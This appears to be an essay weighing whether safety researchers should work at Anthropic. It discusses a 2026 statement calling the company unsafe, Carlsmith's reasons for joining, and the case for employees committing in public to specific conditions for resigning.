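On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories said that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public.

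*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Center for AI Safety said that Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, had dropped its promises to pause unilaterally, and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The promises were part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing risk, until February 2026.

The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and several leading mathematicians. Geoffrey Irving and Charbel-Raphael also signed, so support for the statement wasn't limited to campaigners. But another signatory, Guillaume Verdon, wants AI development to go as fast as possible and presumably doesn't object to racing. Others have commercial interests, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Anthropic's rival xAI and now runs another AI company. People with such different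 aims can agree that Anthropic's reputation is undeserved without agreeing that its work does net harm.

They also didn't claim that Anthropic's rivals are safer. They wrote that they had singled out Anthropic because it presents itself as a safety company, and that its rivals are racing as well. The statement gives a researcher a reason to distrust Anthropic's image, but it doesn't help her compare a job there with one at OpenAI.

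If Anthropic's reputation is better than it deserves, every respected safety researcher who joins may inflate it further. A reader of Ellen's post asked whether 80,000 Hours has a similar effect by listing the jobs, since people who trust its advice may come to trust the employers it recommends.

Carlsmith responded by publishing his disagreements. He wrote that he was substantially more worried than the typical Anthropic employee about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. He also noted that some early investors seem to have believed Anthropic was committed to staying behind the frontier, and said it would count against the company if it had made such a promise and broken it.

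This protects careful readers, but probably few others. His post is long and has 25 footnotes. A student who hears that a well-known writer on AI risk has joined Anthropic may never open it, and an investor almost certainly won't. Readers also can't learn from the post what he thinks of decisions made after it, such as the one to drop the promises to pause.

An employee in that position could also publish a one-paragraph version, revise it after every major policy change, and ask her employer not to use her name in recruitment or lobbying. If the company refused, that would be some evidence that it had hired her partly for her name.

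### Is it wrong to take part?

Bengio asked company staff to consider whether their work might be bringing humanity closer to catastrophe, and whether they wanted any part in that. Someone could refuse without calculating the consequences, on the view that it is wrong to help impose a serious risk of death on people who never agreed to it, even if somebody else would otherwise do the job. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* lists a form of this objection and accepts that it may apply even to a role that promotes safety.

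The replacement example doesn't refute this claim, because being replaceable doesn't excuse what a person does. Carlsmith recognises this when he writes that even if working for a harmful institution has good results, whether it is permissible is a further question.

He accepts much of what the objection assumes. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that a wiser world wouldn't allow any of today's companies to build superintelligence. In his view, medical and economic benefits don't justify the danger at present, and the only viable defence for trying is that someone else might do it anyway. But he has a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows at AI companies, including Hubinger, are right to work there. He doesn't try to settle the whole argument.

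One commenter found it incredible that Carlsmith could write what read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic and then take the job, and accused him of rationalising a choice he knew to be wrong. Another replied that he probably just weighed the objections differently. The first commenter's stronger point was that Carlsmith could have worked for an international treaty instead. A job can be permissible without being the best one available, and Carlsmith had said he was also unsure whether this one was the best.

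An intuition about people one knows and likes is weak evidence, since it is painful to think that friends are doing something terrible. But a strict rule against contributing in any way would forbid a large part of the field. Outside researchers also help the companies when they publish techniques that the companies adopt. A reader of *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* pointed out that much independent safety work has the same drawbacks as company work, including the risk of speeding up AI development.

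A narrower rule might forbid only building the dangerous systems. It would apply clearly to an engineer who makes models more capable, but much less clearly to a colleague who tests them for danger. The colleague could be compared to a doctor who treats injured workers at an illegal factory. The doctor helps keep the factory running, but few people would blame her as much as they blame the owner. Her defense is weaker if she owns shares in the factory, or if the owner uses her presence to reassure inspectors.

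A rule of never joining would also have deprived the public of some of its best warnings. Antonin (2026), in *Good people refuse to do bad things*, praises Coxon for giving up his shares to speak, and compares him with a Facebook employee who faced a similar choice after seeing the company's internal research. Both had useful things to tell the public because they had taken the jobs. That doesn't show they were right to take them, but it makes "never join" harder to defend than "don't stay once you know".

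### Conditions for quitting

Almost anyone joining a company would promise to leave if she came to think the work was harmful, but the job may change her judgement before she has to apply it. A promise to leave if a specific event occurs is therefore safer than one that depends on her reaching a conclusion.

Carlsmith publicly stated two conditions. The first concerned his ability to keep writing publicly, which readers can partly check by seeing what he publishes. The second was that he hoped to admit his mistake and leave if he decided that joining had been wrong, which depends entirely on his future judgement. He thought the most likely reason for him to leave would be finding better work elsewhere.

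He also wrote that Anthropic might one day need to drop out of the race, and wished he were more confident that it would. A reader asked what conditions would call for this, since the post didn't name any, and whether investors would simply replace Amodei. Someone replied that investors couldn't dismiss him on their own because, as of November 2024, a trust held three of the five board seats. They added that a large enough majority of shareholders might be able to change the trust first.

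Anthropic once had public conditions for pausing on its own, but it removed them. Three months earlier, Carlsmith had written that companies' freedom to revise such policies, even when they follow their own procedures, showed the limits of relying on voluntary promises. Even a specific, public condition can fail if the company that set it can cancel it when it becomes a burden.

An Anthropic employee could have made staying conditional on the company's promise to pause. If she had written in 2025, "I will resign if the company drops its commitment to pause", she would have had to resign in February 2026 to keep her word. She could have announced this specific condition without revealing anything confidential, and outsiders could have seen whether she followed through.

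She might still have stayed if the new policy had been better in other ways, her next shares had been about to vest, or none of her colleagues had been leaving. She could have made it easier to keep her word by deciding beforehand which exceptions would count, such as a law that imposed a stronger duty to pause. Without any exceptions, she might have had to resign over a change that made people safer.

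Her resignation alone would probably not have changed the company's decision. But if 200 employees had publicly adopted the same condition, managers would have known in advance that they could lose 200 people at once if they dropped the promise, and they might have kept it.
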